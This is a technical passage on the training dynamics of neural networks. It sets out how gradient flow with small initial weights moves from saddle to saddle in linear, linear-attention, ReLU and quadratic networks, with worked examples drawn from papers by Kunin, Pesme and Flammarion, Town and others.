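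Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have unit variance and the target is y = 3x₁ + x₂. The loss starts at ½(9 + 1) = 5. The inputs have correlations of 3 and 1 with the target, so their running totals are 3t and t in rescaled time. When the first total reaches 1 at t = 1/3, the first coefficient jumps to 3, which leaves a loss of ½ · 1² = 0.5. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, the second input still has a correlation of 1 with the residual, and its total continues from 1/3 at the same rate. When it reaches 1 at t = 1, the second coefficient jumps to 1 and the loss drops to zero. Multiplying by log(1/α) converts the two jump times to ordinary time, which gives about 4.6 and 13.8 for α = 10⁻⁶.

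Kunin and colleagues prove that, as α goes to zero, the saddles and jump times of AGF converge to those of Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm. The proof is possible because the utility of each dormant neuron has an exact formula on every plateau, even while the neuron is still turning. If a neuron's input has correlation b with the target, its accumulated utility on the first plateau is

S(t) = log cosh(2ηbt) / (2η), with η = −log(√2 α).

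For large z, log cosh z is close to |z| − log 2, so as α shrinks and η grows, S(t) approaches |b|t, the absolute value of the running total. For α = 10⁻⁶, S(t) and |b|t differ by at most about 0.026, so AGF predicts the first activation in the example at t ≈ 0.342 rather than 0.333.

Pesme and Flammarion had already proved that gradient flow itself converges to the output of their algorithm. Together, the two theorems show that AGF and gradient flow have the same limit in diagonal linear networks. Their assumptions are mild. Each neuron must start with one weight at √2 α and the other at zero, and the inputs must be in general position, a condition that holds with probability one for data from a continuous distribution. The convergence is uniform on any stretch of time that excludes the jumps, where the limit is discontinuous. But the theorem gives no convergence rate, and Pesme and Flammarion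 found in experiments that the agreement at a given α quickly worsens after each saddle.

They also show that the simple pattern of the example still holds when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the coefficients are few and well separated. Each coefficient then activates at a time close to one over its absolute value, and none deactivates.

Neurons can become dormant again when the inputs are more strongly correlated. In an example adapted from Pesme and Flammarion, the first input has variance 1, the second has variance 0.1, and their covariance is 0.2. The target is y = −0.2x₁ + 2x₂.

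| Rescaled time of the jump | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Loss after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6.67 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| 23.3 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The first input enters the target with a negative coefficient, but it correlates positively with the target because it tends to rise and fall with the second input. Its correlation is the higher of the two, 0.2 against 0.16, so its neuron activates first, with the wrong sign. When the second neuron activates, the loss would be lowest with a first coefficient of −0.2, but the coefficient cannot cross zero during the drop, so it stops at zero and the first neuron becomes dormant again.

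The first neuron's running total is still 1 at that point. The correlation between its input and the new residual is −0.12, so the total takes 2/0.12 ≈ 16.7 units of time to fall from 1 to −1. Two neurons therefore produce three drops, so the number of rounds in AGF can exceed the number of neurons. For d inputs, Pesme and Flammarion prove that there are at most 2^d jumps. They also prove that the loss falls at every jump and that the final coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values among all coefficients that minimize the loss.

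The position of a saddle is not enough to predict the next jump, which depends on the running totals and so on everything that happened before. Many people believe instead that gradient flow leaves each saddle in the direction of steepest downward curvature. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this rule would reproduce orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one input at a time and refits all the chosen coefficients without sign constraints. In the example, it would reach the minimum after two steps and miss the plateau at 0.012.

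### Fully connected linear networks

In a fully connected linear network, f(x) = AWx, every hidden neuron receives every input, and the network may have several outputs. Counting active neurons does not work here. While the weights are small, all the hidden neurons grow along the same strongest mode, each with its own random share. They generally all become large at the first drop, but AW has only rank one, and the network still has to learn the other modes.

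Kunin and colleagues therefore replace the neurons with the singular modes of AW. A mode is active if its singular value is of order one and dormant if its singular value is close to zero. Each round moves one mode from dormant to active, so the rank of AW rises by one. Unlike separate neurons, dormant modes cannot all align in the same direction, because they are orthogonal to one another.

S_xx is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and S_yx contains the covariances between the targets and the inputs. At the start, the residual is the target, and the dormant modes turn towards the singular modes of S_yx. A dormant mode that has lined up with a singular mode with singular value σ has utility σ/2, so its accumulated utility grows at rate σ in rescaled time.

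Cost minimization then becomes a classical statistical problem known as reduced-rank regression: find the linear map of rank k with the lowest loss. The solution, which Kunin and colleagues take from work by Izenman in 1975, starts from the ordinary least-squares map S_yx S_xx⁻¹ and projects its output onto k directions. These directions are the top k eigenvectors of

S_yx S_xx⁻¹ S_yxᵀ.

This is the covariance matrix of the least-squares predictions. When the target is an exact linear function of the inputs, as Kunin and colleagues assume, it is also the covariance matrix of the targets, so the best rank-k map captures the k output directions along which the targets vary most.

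Let μ₁, μ₂, … be the eigenvalues of this matrix in decreasing order, and let Pₖ be the projection onto its top k eigenvectors. After k drops, the covariance between the residual and the inputs is (I − Pₖ) S_yx, where I is the identity matrix. Write σᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the i-th largest singular value of this projected matrix. Kunin and colleagues' Conjecture 4.1 then states that, as α goes to zero, gradient flow learns one rank at a time, with the following sequence:

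- after k drops, the network computes Pₖ S_yx S_xx⁻¹ x;
- the loss is then ½(μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …);
- the lengths Δ₁, Δ₂, … of the plateaus satisfy σₖ⁽⁰⁾Δ₁ + σₖ₋₁⁽¹⁾Δ₂ + … + σ₁⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾Δₖ = 1 for every k.

The last condition tracks the accumulated utility of the mode that activates in round k. This mode ranks k-th on the first plateau and moves up one place after each drop, until it ranks first and its accumulated utility reaches the threshold of 1.

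An eigenvalue of S_yx S_xx⁻¹ S_yxᵀ therefore determines how far the loss falls in each drop, while the singular values of the projected S_yx determine when it falls. For example, if an input of variance v affects only one output, with coefficient b, and is uncorrelated with the other inputs, its singular value is bv and its eigenvalue is b²v. The mode activates at time 1/3 both when v = 1 and b = 3 and when v = 9 and b = 1/3, but it lowers the loss by 4.5 in the first case and by only 0.5 in the second.

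Correlated inputs change both quantities. Suppose a network has two outputs with targets 3x₁ and x₂, and both inputs have unit variance. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the predictions are the same as for the diagonal network, with the loss falling from 5 to 0.5 at time 1/3 and to 0 at time 1. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the singular values of S_yx are about 3.48 and 0.65, and the first mode activates earlier, at time 0.29. The eigenvalues are about 9.27 and 0.73, so the loss falls from 5 to 0.36. By then the second mode has accumulated a utility of 0.19. The projected matrix has a singular value of 0.72, so the second mode needs another 1.13 units of time to accumulate the remaining 0.81. It activates at time 1.42, later than with uncorrelated inputs.

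The first mode also turns during its drop. When it activates, its output direction is about 15 degrees from the axis of the first output, matching the top singular mode of S_yx. By the end of the drop, the angle is about 10 degrees, matching the top eigenvector of the targets' covariance matrix.

Kunin and colleagues tested the conjecture on Gaussian inputs whose variances followed a power law, with targets generated by a random linear map. The predicted times and levels agreed well with the singular values of AW during training. Kunin and colleagues also note that the procedure is identical to greedy low-rank learning, an algorithm that Li, Luo and Lyu proposed to describe gradient flow in matrix factorization.

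The conjecture is easier to check when S_xx commutes with S_yxᵀ S_yx, which means the principal directions of the inputs are also the input directions of the modes. The dormant modes then keep their directions after each drop, and the k-th mode activates at time 1/σₖ, where σₖ is the k-th singular value of S_yx. Kunin and colleagues regard the conjecture as confirmed in this case, because the result agrees with a sequence that Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien derived for gradient flow. But the stated loss levels also hold only if the singular values and the eigenvalues rank the modes in the same order. The two orders differ in the previous section's example with input variances of 4 and 1, so gradient flow first settles at a higher loss than the conjecture predicts.

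Uncorrelated inputs of equal variance avoid this problem, since each eigenvalue is then proportional to the square of the corresponding singular value. For such inputs, Martin and colleagues prove the whole sequence starting from their special initial weights, and they check that each intermediate resting point is a saddle.

The conjecture remains open for general inputs because the dormant modes have to change direction after each drop. A theorem from linear algebra guarantees that the new singular values interlace with the old ones, but it does not relate the new modes' directions to the old ones, and those directions determine how much accumulated utility carries over to each new mode. Martin and colleagues warn that for a general input covariance the learning order "may depend on the trajectory itself."

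### Linear attention

Kunin and colleagues also apply AGF to a simplified transformer. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in a sequence, using several heads that work in parallel. The heads in this model are linear, without the normalization that standard attention applies to its weights.

The task is linear regression in context. Each prompt contains N examples (xₙ, yₙ) with yₙ = β · xₙ, followed by a new input x′ whose value the network has to predict. The coefficients β are drawn at random for every prompt, so the network cannot store them in its weights and has to infer them from the examples. Kunin and colleagues set most of the parameters to zero at the start, and these stay at zero throughout training. The prediction then reduces to a sum over heads,

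ŷ = Σₕ Vₕ (Qₕ · x′) Σₙ yₙ (Kₕ · xₙ),

where the number Vₕ and the vectors Qₕ and Kₕ are the value, query and key weights of head h. Each term contains all three once, so a head behaves like a neuron with κ = 3.

Let γ₁ > γ₂ > … be the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal components e₁, e₂, …. Once the network has learned the first k − 1 components, the utility of a dormant head is

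U = N V Qᵀ ( S_xx² − γ₁² e₁e₁ᵀ − … − γₖ₋₁² eₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁ᵀ ) K.

The variance enters squared because the examples and the new input each contribute one factor of it. At unit norm the utility is highest when Q and K both lie along eₖ and the three weights have equal norms of 1/√3. The maximum is

N γₖ² / (3√3).

Dormant heads therefore turn towards the unlearned component with the largest variance. A head aligned with e₁ loses its utility once another head has learned that component, and can regain it only from whatever small part of its weights still points along the other components.

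Cost minimization is simple in this model because the principal components are orthogonal. The loss splits into separate terms for the active heads, so the older heads stay at rest and only the new one changes. It keeps its direction, and its strength, the product that multiplies the sum over examples along eₖ, settles at 1/(T + (N + 1)γₖ), where T is the sum of all the variances. The loss after k drops is

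½ ( T − Σᵢ N γᵢ² / (T + (N + 1)γᵢ) ), with the sum over i from 1 to k.

For ten examples per prompt and two components with variances 2 and 1, the highest utilities are about 7.7 and 1.9. The loss starts at 1.5, drops to 0.7 and ends at about 0.34. Ten noiseless examples are enough to determine the two coefficients exactly, but these heads cannot correct for how the inputs are distributed in each prompt. As the number of examples grows, that distribution varies less between prompts, and the final loss approaches zero.

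The timing is less precise than the loss levels because Kunin and colleagues use only the previous section's lower bound on the wait. In the example, the bound for the second component is four times the bound for the first if the largest dormant head has the same norm. The bound does not become exact as α shrinks, because with κ = 3 the heads always take a finite fraction of the plateau to turn.

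The formulas for the utility and the loss levels are exact for AGF. To support the claim that gradient flow follows the same path, Kunin and colleagues ran AGF numerically and found that it closely matched the growth of the components during training. The loss levels also agree with those that Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe had derived for this model.

### The general case

Nobody has proved that AGF and gradient flow converge to each other in two-layer networks in general. The proof for diagonal networks relies on exact formulas that most other networks don't have. A general proof would have to show that the active neurons settle near the predicted saddle after each drop, and that the drop leaves the dormant neurons with the norms and directions that determine the next activation.

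Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, extend their earlier theorem on dormant neurons near a saddle to fully connected networks of any depth. In their experiments, gradient descent left such a saddle and approached another of the same kind, and neurons whose weights had vanished near the first saddle stayed at zero until the network reached the second. Kumar and Haupt could not prove that this always happens, and they describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

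They also turned the pattern into a training method. Neuron Pursuit begins with one neuron in each layer, trains the network by gradient descent, adds a neuron with specially chosen weights, and trains the enlarged network again. AGF starts with all its neurons and must predict which one activates next and when. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that loss curves in practice do not always have visible steps, and that AGF may therefore describe only some training regimes.

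## ReLU networks that add one neuron at a time

AGF is defined for every activation with σ(0) = 0, including ReLU, but Kunin and colleagues worked out its predictions only for linear networks, linear attention and quadratic networks. ReLU is harder because a neuron may respond to different data points as its weights change direction. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, remove this difficulty by assuming that the training inputs are orthogonal to one another. They prove that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow jumps from saddle to saddle and activates one new neuron at each jump. They also give an algorithm that computes the saddles and jump times from the data and initial weights, without training the network.

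### One ReLU neuron on orthogonal inputs

Suppose the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ are mutually orthogonal unit vectors with non-zero labels y₁, …, yₙ, so n is at most the input dimension. A linear function can fit these data exactly, but a single ReLU neuron cannot fit both positive and negative labels because its output never changes sign. A network needs separate neurons for the positive and negative labels.

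Orthogonality simplifies the equation for the input weights. Taking the inner product of dw/dt with xᵢ removes every other data point from the average, which leaves

d(w · xᵢ)/dt = (a/n) r(xᵢ) if w · xᵢ > 0, and 0 if w · xᵢ < 0.

Suppose the neuron starts with a positive output weight a equal to the norm of w. The conserved difference from the previous section is then zero, so a stays positive. While the network's output is close to zero, r(xᵢ) is simply yᵢ, and there are three cases:

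- If w · xᵢ is negative, the neuron does not respond to the point, and w · xᵢ never changes.
- If w · xᵢ and yᵢ are both positive, the response grows.
- If w · xᵢ is positive and yᵢ is negative, the response shrinks to zero and stays there.

A neuron can therefore stop responding to a point but can never start responding to one. Early in training, a neuron with a positive output weight stops responding to points with negative labels, but keeps responding to the points with positive labels that it responded to at the start. We call the set of points it keeps S, and say that the neuron covers them. For a neuron with a negative output weight, S contains the points with negative labels that it responded to at the start.

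The neuron's utility is now a(w · D), where

D = (1/n) × the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the points in S.

The neuron turns towards D, or towards −D if a is negative. Its utility at unit norm is then ‖D‖/2. Since κ = 2, its accumulated utility grows at the rate ‖D‖, which is 1/n times the square root of the sum of the squared labels in S.

A direction that covers every point with a positive label would have a higher utility, but most neurons cannot reach it. A point on the inactive side of a neuron's boundary contributes nothing to its gradient, so the neuron cannot turn towards that point. The signs of the initial responses determine where each neuron ends up.

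### Two drops in very wide networks

A sufficiently wide network will contain, by chance, one neuron that covers all the positive labels and another that covers all the negative ones. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) analysed this case in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*. Let D₊ and D₋ be the vectors D for all the positive labels and all the negative labels, and suppose D₊ is longer. As the initialization scale goes to zero, the loss falls exactly twice. The network fits all the positive labels at rescaled time 1/‖D₊‖ and all the negative labels at 1/‖D₋‖, and it stays near a saddle between these two times.

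Several neurons may cover all the positive labels, in which case they grow together. Their combined squared norm u follows

du/dt = 2u(‖D₊‖ − u/n),

which has the same S-shaped solution as a single linear neuron. The final network is equivalent to one with two neurons. Among all weights that fit the data, it has the smallest sum of squares.

In one simulation, the inputs were (−0.5, 1) with label −1 and (2, 1) with label 1, and the network had 60 neurons. The second input is twice as long as the first, so D₊ is twice as long as D₋, and the second drop should come about twice as late as the first. The network left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000.

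The theorem needs a very wide network. A random neuron has a positive output weight with probability one half, and it responds to each point with probability one half. With 64 positive labels, only one neuron in 2⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, has a positive output weight and responds to all 64 points. The initial weights must also be exponentially small in the number of points. In simulations with somewhat larger initial weights, the saddle between the two phases of fitting disappeared.

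For narrower networks, Boursier and colleagues (2022) predicted, without proving it, that training would still reach zero loss but pass through more saddles, one for each kink in the learned function.

### How many neurons it takes to fit the data

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, settled whether the network reaches zero loss. On orthogonal inputs, the network can fit a point only if some neuron covers it, meaning that the neuron responds to the point and its output weight has the right sign. A random neuron covers a given point with probability 1/4, so all m neurons miss it with probability (3/4)^m. The chance that at least one of the n points is left uncovered is therefore at most n(3/4)^m.

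A width of order log n is therefore enough. 25 neurons bring this bound below 5 percent for 64 points, and 59 neurons do so for a million points. A width of order log n is also necessary, because a much narrower network will probably leave some point uncovered.

The proof shows that, for every covered point, at least one suitable neuron keeps responding to it throughout training, which guarantees that the loss keeps falling towards zero. The theorem requires every neuron's output weight to start at least as large as the norm of its input weights, but the initial weights do not have to be small. It therefore also holds when training has no plateaus, and it does not describe the order in which the network fits the points.

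Dana and colleagues did find a sequence of steps in one special case. They divided the points into equal groups, each with labels of one sign, and chose initial weights so that each neuron responded to exactly one group. As the number of points goes to infinity, the network fits the groups one after another. In suitably rescaled time, the loss on each group drops at a time equal to one over the root mean square of its labels.

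These steps do not require tiny initial weights. A neuron that fits a large group must reach a squared norm of order √n, so even a neuron of ordinary size starts small relative to its final size. However, the groups do not overlap, so fitting one does not affect the growth of the neurons assigned to the others. With random initial weights, though, each neuron covers about half of the points whose labels have its sign, and these sets overlap heavily.

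### The algorithm for overlapping sets

Town and colleagues handle these overlaps by tracking each dormant neuron's norm on a logarithmic scale. They write the norm as α^(−ℓ), where ℓ starts at −1 and reaches 0 when the norm reaches one. When time is rescaled by log(1/α), ℓ + 1 equals the neuron's accumulated utility.

1. For each neuron j, find the set Sⱼ of points that it covers at the start. Set ℓⱼ = −1 and mark every point as unfitted.
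2. For each dormant neuron, compute Dⱼ as above, but include only the unfitted points in Sⱼ.
3. Let each exponent ℓⱼ rise at the rate ‖Dⱼ‖. The neuron with the smallest value of −ℓⱼ/‖Dⱼ‖ reaches zero first, and that value is the length of the plateau.
4. Give this neuron the weights that fit all the unfitted points in its set exactly. Leave the other active neurons unchanged.
5. Mark those points as fitted, and return to step 2 if any dormant neuron still covers an unfitted point.

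Steps 2 and 3 correspond to AGF's utility maximization, with the turning treated as instantaneous. Step 4 is cost minimization, which is much simpler here than in the linear networks of the previous section. The new neuron only has to fit points that the older active neurons have not fitted, so those neurons do not move. The new neuron's squared output weight and the squared norm of its input weights both become n‖Dⱼ‖, and the loss falls by n‖Dⱼ‖²/2.

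The first neuron to activate is therefore always the one that can lower the loss most at that time. This may not be true of later neurons, because dormant neurons keep their growth from earlier plateaus even if another neuron has since fitted some of their data points.

A drop can slow a dormant neuron's growth by removing points from its set, but cannot reverse that growth. If other neurons fit all of its points, the neuron stops growing and stays dormant. Active neurons never become dormant again, so there are at most as many drops as neurons. In diagonal linear networks, by contrast, a neuron can activate more than once.

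### Four points and three neurons

In one example, a network of three neurons with positive output weights trains on four orthonormal inputs with labels 4, 3, 2 and 2.5. Neuron A is active on points 1 and 2, B on points 1 and 3, and C only on point 4. The loss starts at (16 + 9 + 4 + 6.25)/8 ≈ 4.41.

On the first plateau, the exponents rise at the following rates:

- A: √(4² + 3²)/4 = 1.25
- B: √(4² + 2²)/4 ≈ 1.118
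- C: 2.5/4 = 0.625

A reaches zero first, at rescaled time 1/1.25 = 0.8. It fits points 1 and 2, and the loss drops by 25/8 = 3.125.

By then B's exponent has risen to about −0.11 and C's to −0.5. Point 1 no longer contributes to B's growth, so B's rate falls to 2/4 = 0.5, while C's rate stays at 0.625. B's exponent still reaches zero first, after another 0.11/0.5 ≈ 0.21 units of time, whereas C's needs 0.8.

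| Rescaled time | Points fitted | Exponent of A | Exponent of B | Exponent of C | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4.41 |
| 0.8 | 1 and 2, by A | 0 | −0.11 | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| 1.01 | 3, by B | 0 | 0 | −0.37 | 0.78 |
| 1.6 | 4, by C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B activates before C, even though B lowers the loss by 0.5 and C lowers it by 0.78. B grew mostly while point 1 was still unfitted, although it never fits that point. If B had covered only point 3 from the start, it would have activated at time 2, after C. For C to activate before B, point 4 would need a label above about 3.96, and C would then lower the loss by almost four times as much as B.

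A rule that always chose the dormant neuron with the highest current utility would also get the order wrong, because it would choose C after the first drop.

The plateau between A and B appears only if the initial weights are extremely small. With α = 10⁻⁶, it should last 0.21 × log(10⁶) ≈ 2.9 units of ordinary time. But B's output takes about 4.4 units to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final value, so the two drops would overlap. With α = e⁻⁵⁰⁰, the plateau lasts about 106 units and is clearly visible.

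### What the theorem assumes and how the proof works

Town and colleagues prove that gradient flow in rescaled time converges to the output of this algorithm as α goes to zero. The convergence is uniform on any closed and bounded stretch of time that contains no jump. Besides orthogonal inputs of length one, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every neuron starts with input weights of norm α in a random direction and an output weight of α or −α.
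- If a neuron's response to a point reaches zero, it stays at zero. This matches common software, which sets the derivative of the ReLU to zero at its kink.
- Some neuron covers each point, every neuron covers at least one point, and no two neurons cover the same set.
- Two neurons never tie for the next activation.

The assumption on the sets holds with high probability if the width is at least of order log n but far below exponential in n. The upper limit exists because very wide networks contain many neurons with identical sets. Town and colleagues believe they could remove this limit by treating such neurons as one. Ties have probability zero if the labels come from a continuous distribution.

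The proof first shows that, almost immediately in rescaled time, neurons with positive output weights stop responding to inputs with negative labels, and likewise neurons with negative output weights to inputs with positive labels. From then on, the network consists of two independent parts, and its loss curve is the sum of two staircases. The rest of the proof therefore only needs to consider positive labels.

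The proof then moves from one saddle to the next by induction and divides the time around each jump into three phases:

1. Slow growth. The next neuron's norm rises to a small power of α. All the dormant neurons keep their directions, and the fitted points stay fitted.
2. Rapid fitting. The neuron grows to its final norm, almost instantly in rescaled time.
3. Realignment. Dormant neurons that have just lost points turn towards their new vectors Dⱼ, also almost instantly, and then go on growing.

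Rapid fitting is the hardest phase to control, because the new neuron may still respond to points that other neurons have already fitted. In the example, B still responds to point 1 when it activates, so its growth could worsen A's fit there. The proof considers the error on the fitted points and how much the neuron turns towards them, bounds each in terms of the other, and shows that both remain small. This problem does not arise in the 2022 proof for very wide networks, because its two groups of neurons fit separate points.

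Town and colleagues describe their result as the first rigorous proof of incremental learning for ReLU networks. The 2022 theorem had already established two steps with a saddle between them, so the new contribution is the proof for longer sequences, where one step affects the timing of the next. Kumar and Haupt (2025) listed several other proofs for nonlinear two-layer networks, all for specific training data.

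### Six neurons and 64 points

To test the algorithm, Town and colleagues trained a six-neuron network on 64 orthonormal inputs in 64 dimensions. The labels were absolute values of normally distributed random numbers, so that the plot would show one staircase instead of two. The initial norm was e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. To avoid numerical errors with such small numbers, the program stored each neuron's weights at a scale near one and kept the logarithm of the true scale separately.

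The loss dropped when the algorithm predicted it would, and with each drop the network fit another group of points. The first drop came at about epoch 507,000, which is close to a rough estimate. A neuron that covers half of the points has ‖D‖ ≈ 0.09, so at the learning rate of 0.01 it should activate after about 570,000 epochs. The first neuron to activate would have more points than average, or larger labels, and so would activate sooner.

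On a logarithmic scale, the norms of the dormant neurons followed straight lines that became less steep after a drop. B slows down in the same way in the four-point example. The neurons turned quickly towards their new predicted directions after the first drop.

The final loss was below 10⁻²⁰, so the six neurons must have covered all 64 points. That would happen in only about 37 percent of random draws. In the other draws, the algorithm predicts that the loss still falls in steps but ends above zero.

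### Width, the number of steps and the final weights

Width affects how many steps the network takes. If all the labels are positive and equal, and each new neuron covers half of the remaining points, the network would fit 64 points in groups of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which makes seven drops. Town and colleagues use a similar estimate in their proof. They show that about log n activations fit nearly all n points, provided the number of neurons is not too large.

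Wider networks fit more points in the first drop. Each neuron starts with a random set of points, the neuron with the best set activates first, and the best set tends to be larger when there are more neurons. With 64 equal labels, the best of 6 random sets contains about 37 points on average, and the best of 1,000 about 45. At exponential width, one neuron covers all the positive labels, and the sequence shrinks to the two drops of the 2022 theorem.

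The number of steps also affects the size of the final weights. Half of their sum of squares is

√(sum of yᵢ² in the first group) + √(sum of yᵢ² in the second group) + …,

with one term for each active neuron. Splitting a group in two always increases this total, so the smallest possible value has one group for each sign. In the four-point example, the total is 5 + 2 + 2.5 = 9.5, while a single neuron covering all four points would give √35.25 ≈ 5.9.

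Most networks of realistic width therefore don't reach the minimum. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues proved this for training with a small penalty on the squared weights, at any initialization scale, in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (2025). If n* labels have the more common sign, a network with m neurons reaches the minimum of the penalized loss with probability at most m/2^(n*). With 1,000 neurons and n* = 32, that probability is less than one in four million. They conclude the same about reaching the smallest weights that fit the data exactly.

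Town and colleagues show that the network does not miss by much. With high probability, half of the sum of squares is at most

5(√n₊ + √n₋) × (the largest absolute label),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. For labels of comparable size, this grows like √n, as the minimum does. A network that used a separate neuron for every point would have a total of order n.

The square root comes from the halving pattern. With n labels equal to 1, the groups contribute √(n/2) + √(n/4) + √(n/8) + …. This sum is at most about 2.4√n, compared with a minimum of √n. In simulations with networks of logarithmic width, the sum of squares scaled the same way and stayed within a constant factor of the minimum as n grew.

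The bound does not tighten as the network widens, because the proof allows any order of activation. In simulations with 32 points and very small initial weights, however, the final sum of squares approached the minimum as the width increased. When Town and colleagues instead used the default initialization of the software library PyTorch, the sum of squares kept growing with the width. No one has yet proved how the sum of squares depends on the width when the initial weights are small.

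### Groups of points as features

In this setting, each feature is a group of data points that one neuron fits during a single drop in the loss. These groups depend on the initial weights as well as the data. When a ReLU network is trained on orthogonal inputs, a different random initialization produces different groups, whereas the singular modes of a linear network stay the same.

Suppose the initial weights in the four-point example are redrawn so that one neuron covers points 1 and 2 and another covers points 3 and 4. The first neuron still activates at time 0.8, but the second now fits both of its points at about time 1.25, lowering the loss by 1.28. Points 3 and 4 now count as one feature instead of two. If a single neuron covers all four points, the loss falls to zero at time 0.67.

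The groups also depend on earlier drops. B starts with points 1 and 3 but fits only point 3, because A has already fitted point 1. If A had started without point 1, B would have fitted points 1 and 3 together.

Orthogonal inputs don't resemble each other, so only the sign and size of their labels connect the points in a group. Little therefore favors one grouping over another, and the groups depend on chance unless the network has exponential width.

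### Correlated inputs

If the inputs are correlated, a neuron's response to a point also changes because of the other points. The equation for an orthogonal input becomes

d(w · xᵢ)/dt = (a/n) × the sum of r(xₖ)(xₖ · xᵢ) over all points k to which the neuron responds.

Neurons can now gain points. If point 4 in the example has a positive inner product with points 1 and 2, A's response to point 4 rises as A turns towards those two points, and A starts to cover point 4 before activating. The initial signs then no longer determine which points each neuron covers, and a new neuron can disturb the fit on points that it did not cover at the start.

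In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) generated the labels with a single ReLU neuron and assumed that every input lies within 45 degrees of that neuron's direction. While the weights are small, neurons with positive output weights become active on more training inputs until they all point in nearly the same direction. Neurons with negative output weights become inactive on every training input. The aligned neurons then stay together as they grow and turn to match the neuron that produced the labels. The whole process involves a single departure from the saddle at zero, however wide the network is.

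The final weights in this case need not have the smallest sum of squares. Chistikov and colleagues found data for which gradient flow finds a solution with one direction, although a network with two directions fits equally well with smaller weights. This contradicts the expectation in the 2022 paper on orthogonal inputs that small initial weights would lead to the smallest solution more generally. The 2025 paper by Boursier and colleagues adds that a small penalty on the weights does not help on a family of correlated data sets. The network still ends up equivalent to a single neuron, even though a better solution exists.

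With many correlated points, the directions depend less on chance. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) note that for n orthogonal points, there are on the order of 2ⁿ directions towards which small neurons can turn. When the number of points is large compared with the dimension, the possible directions cluster around those that the underlying distribution determines. Boursier and Flammarion expect only a few of these for simple targets.

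A network whose neurons point in only a few directions behaves like a much narrower one, so it may be unable to fit the data. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a noisy linear target. Once the number of training points exceeds roughly the cube of the input dimension, the network ends up close to the ordinary least-squares solution, whatever its width. Its training loss stays above zero, but it predicts new data well because it fits little of the noise.

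In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove a related result for classification with a slightly smoothed ReLU and almost no assumptions about the data. The neurons that dominate early in training point in directions that maximize the absolute value of a function of the data, which is equivalent to the utility at the origin. These directions do not depend on the network's width. The general theorem covers training only until the neurons' weights reach ordinary size, not the later steps.

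It is unclear how far the results for orthogonal inputs extend to nearly orthogonal ones. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and Dana and colleagues prove that training on them still reaches zero loss if the number of points is at most of order √d, where d is the dimension. In their simulations with d = 100, networks usually reached zero loss with up to about 2,900 points, far more than the proof covers.

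The sequence of steps is more sensitive to correlations. The 2022 analysis extends to inputs whose inner products are about as small as the initial weights, but random inputs have much larger inner products. In 10,000 dimensions these are typically around 0.01, and they do not shrink as α goes to zero. Town and colleagues suggest weakly correlated inputs, and clusters of inputs with orthogonal centres, as possible next cases for a proof.

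## Quadratic networks that learn one frequency at a time

When a ReLU network learns orthogonal inputs, the groups of points it fits depend partly on chance. A quadratic network that learns to add numbers modulo p can instead have features that the data determine in advance, namely waves of different frequencies. Earlier studies of the inner workings of trained networks had found that they add numbers by combining such waves. Kunin and colleagues used AGF to explain how the waves arise during training and in what order.

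### Numbers as shifted vectors

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 17 + 5 = 2 modulo 20. The encoding vector x is a list of p values with mean zero, and x(a) is x shifted cyclically by a places. The network receives x(a) and x(b), which stand for a and b, and has to output x(a + b). It trains on all p² pairs (a, b).

Each hidden neuron has two vectors of input weights, u and v, and a vector of output weights, w. It computes

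f(a, b) = (u · x(a) + v · x(b))² w.

The discrete Fourier transform writes x as a sum of cosine waves, where the wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the p positions. Its coefficient x̂ₖ is a complex number whose magnitude |x̂ₖ| gives the strength of that wave and whose phase gives its shift.

### Why the utility splits by frequency

Expanding the square in f(a, b) gives (u · x(a))², (v · x(b))² and 2(u · x(a))(v · x(b)). The first term depends only on a. For fixed a, as b takes all its values, the target x(a + b) takes the value of every shift of x, and these shifts average to zero. The first term is therefore uncorrelated with the target, and so is the second. Marchetti and colleagues use the same averaging argument to prove that no linear network can solve the task.

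Only the product contributes to the utility at the start of training, which is the average of

2(u · x(a))(v · x(b))(w · x(a + b))

over all pairs. As a function of a, the factor u · x(a) is a sum of waves, and the wave of frequency k has a strength proportional to |ûₖ||x̂ₖ|. The other two factors are similar sums of waves in b and in a + b. The product of a wave in a, a wave in b and a wave in a + b averages to zero unless all three have the same frequency. The utility is therefore a sum with one term per frequency. For odd p it is

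U = (4/p³) × the sum of |x̂ₖ|³ |ûₖ| |v̂ₖ| |ŵₖ| cos φₖ over k from 1 to (p − 1)/2,

where φₖ is the phase of ûₖ plus the phase of v̂ₖ, minus the phases of ŵₖ and x̂ₖ. The strength |x̂ₖ| enters cubed because each of the three factors contributes it once. The neuron's own weights also enter three times, so κ = 3.

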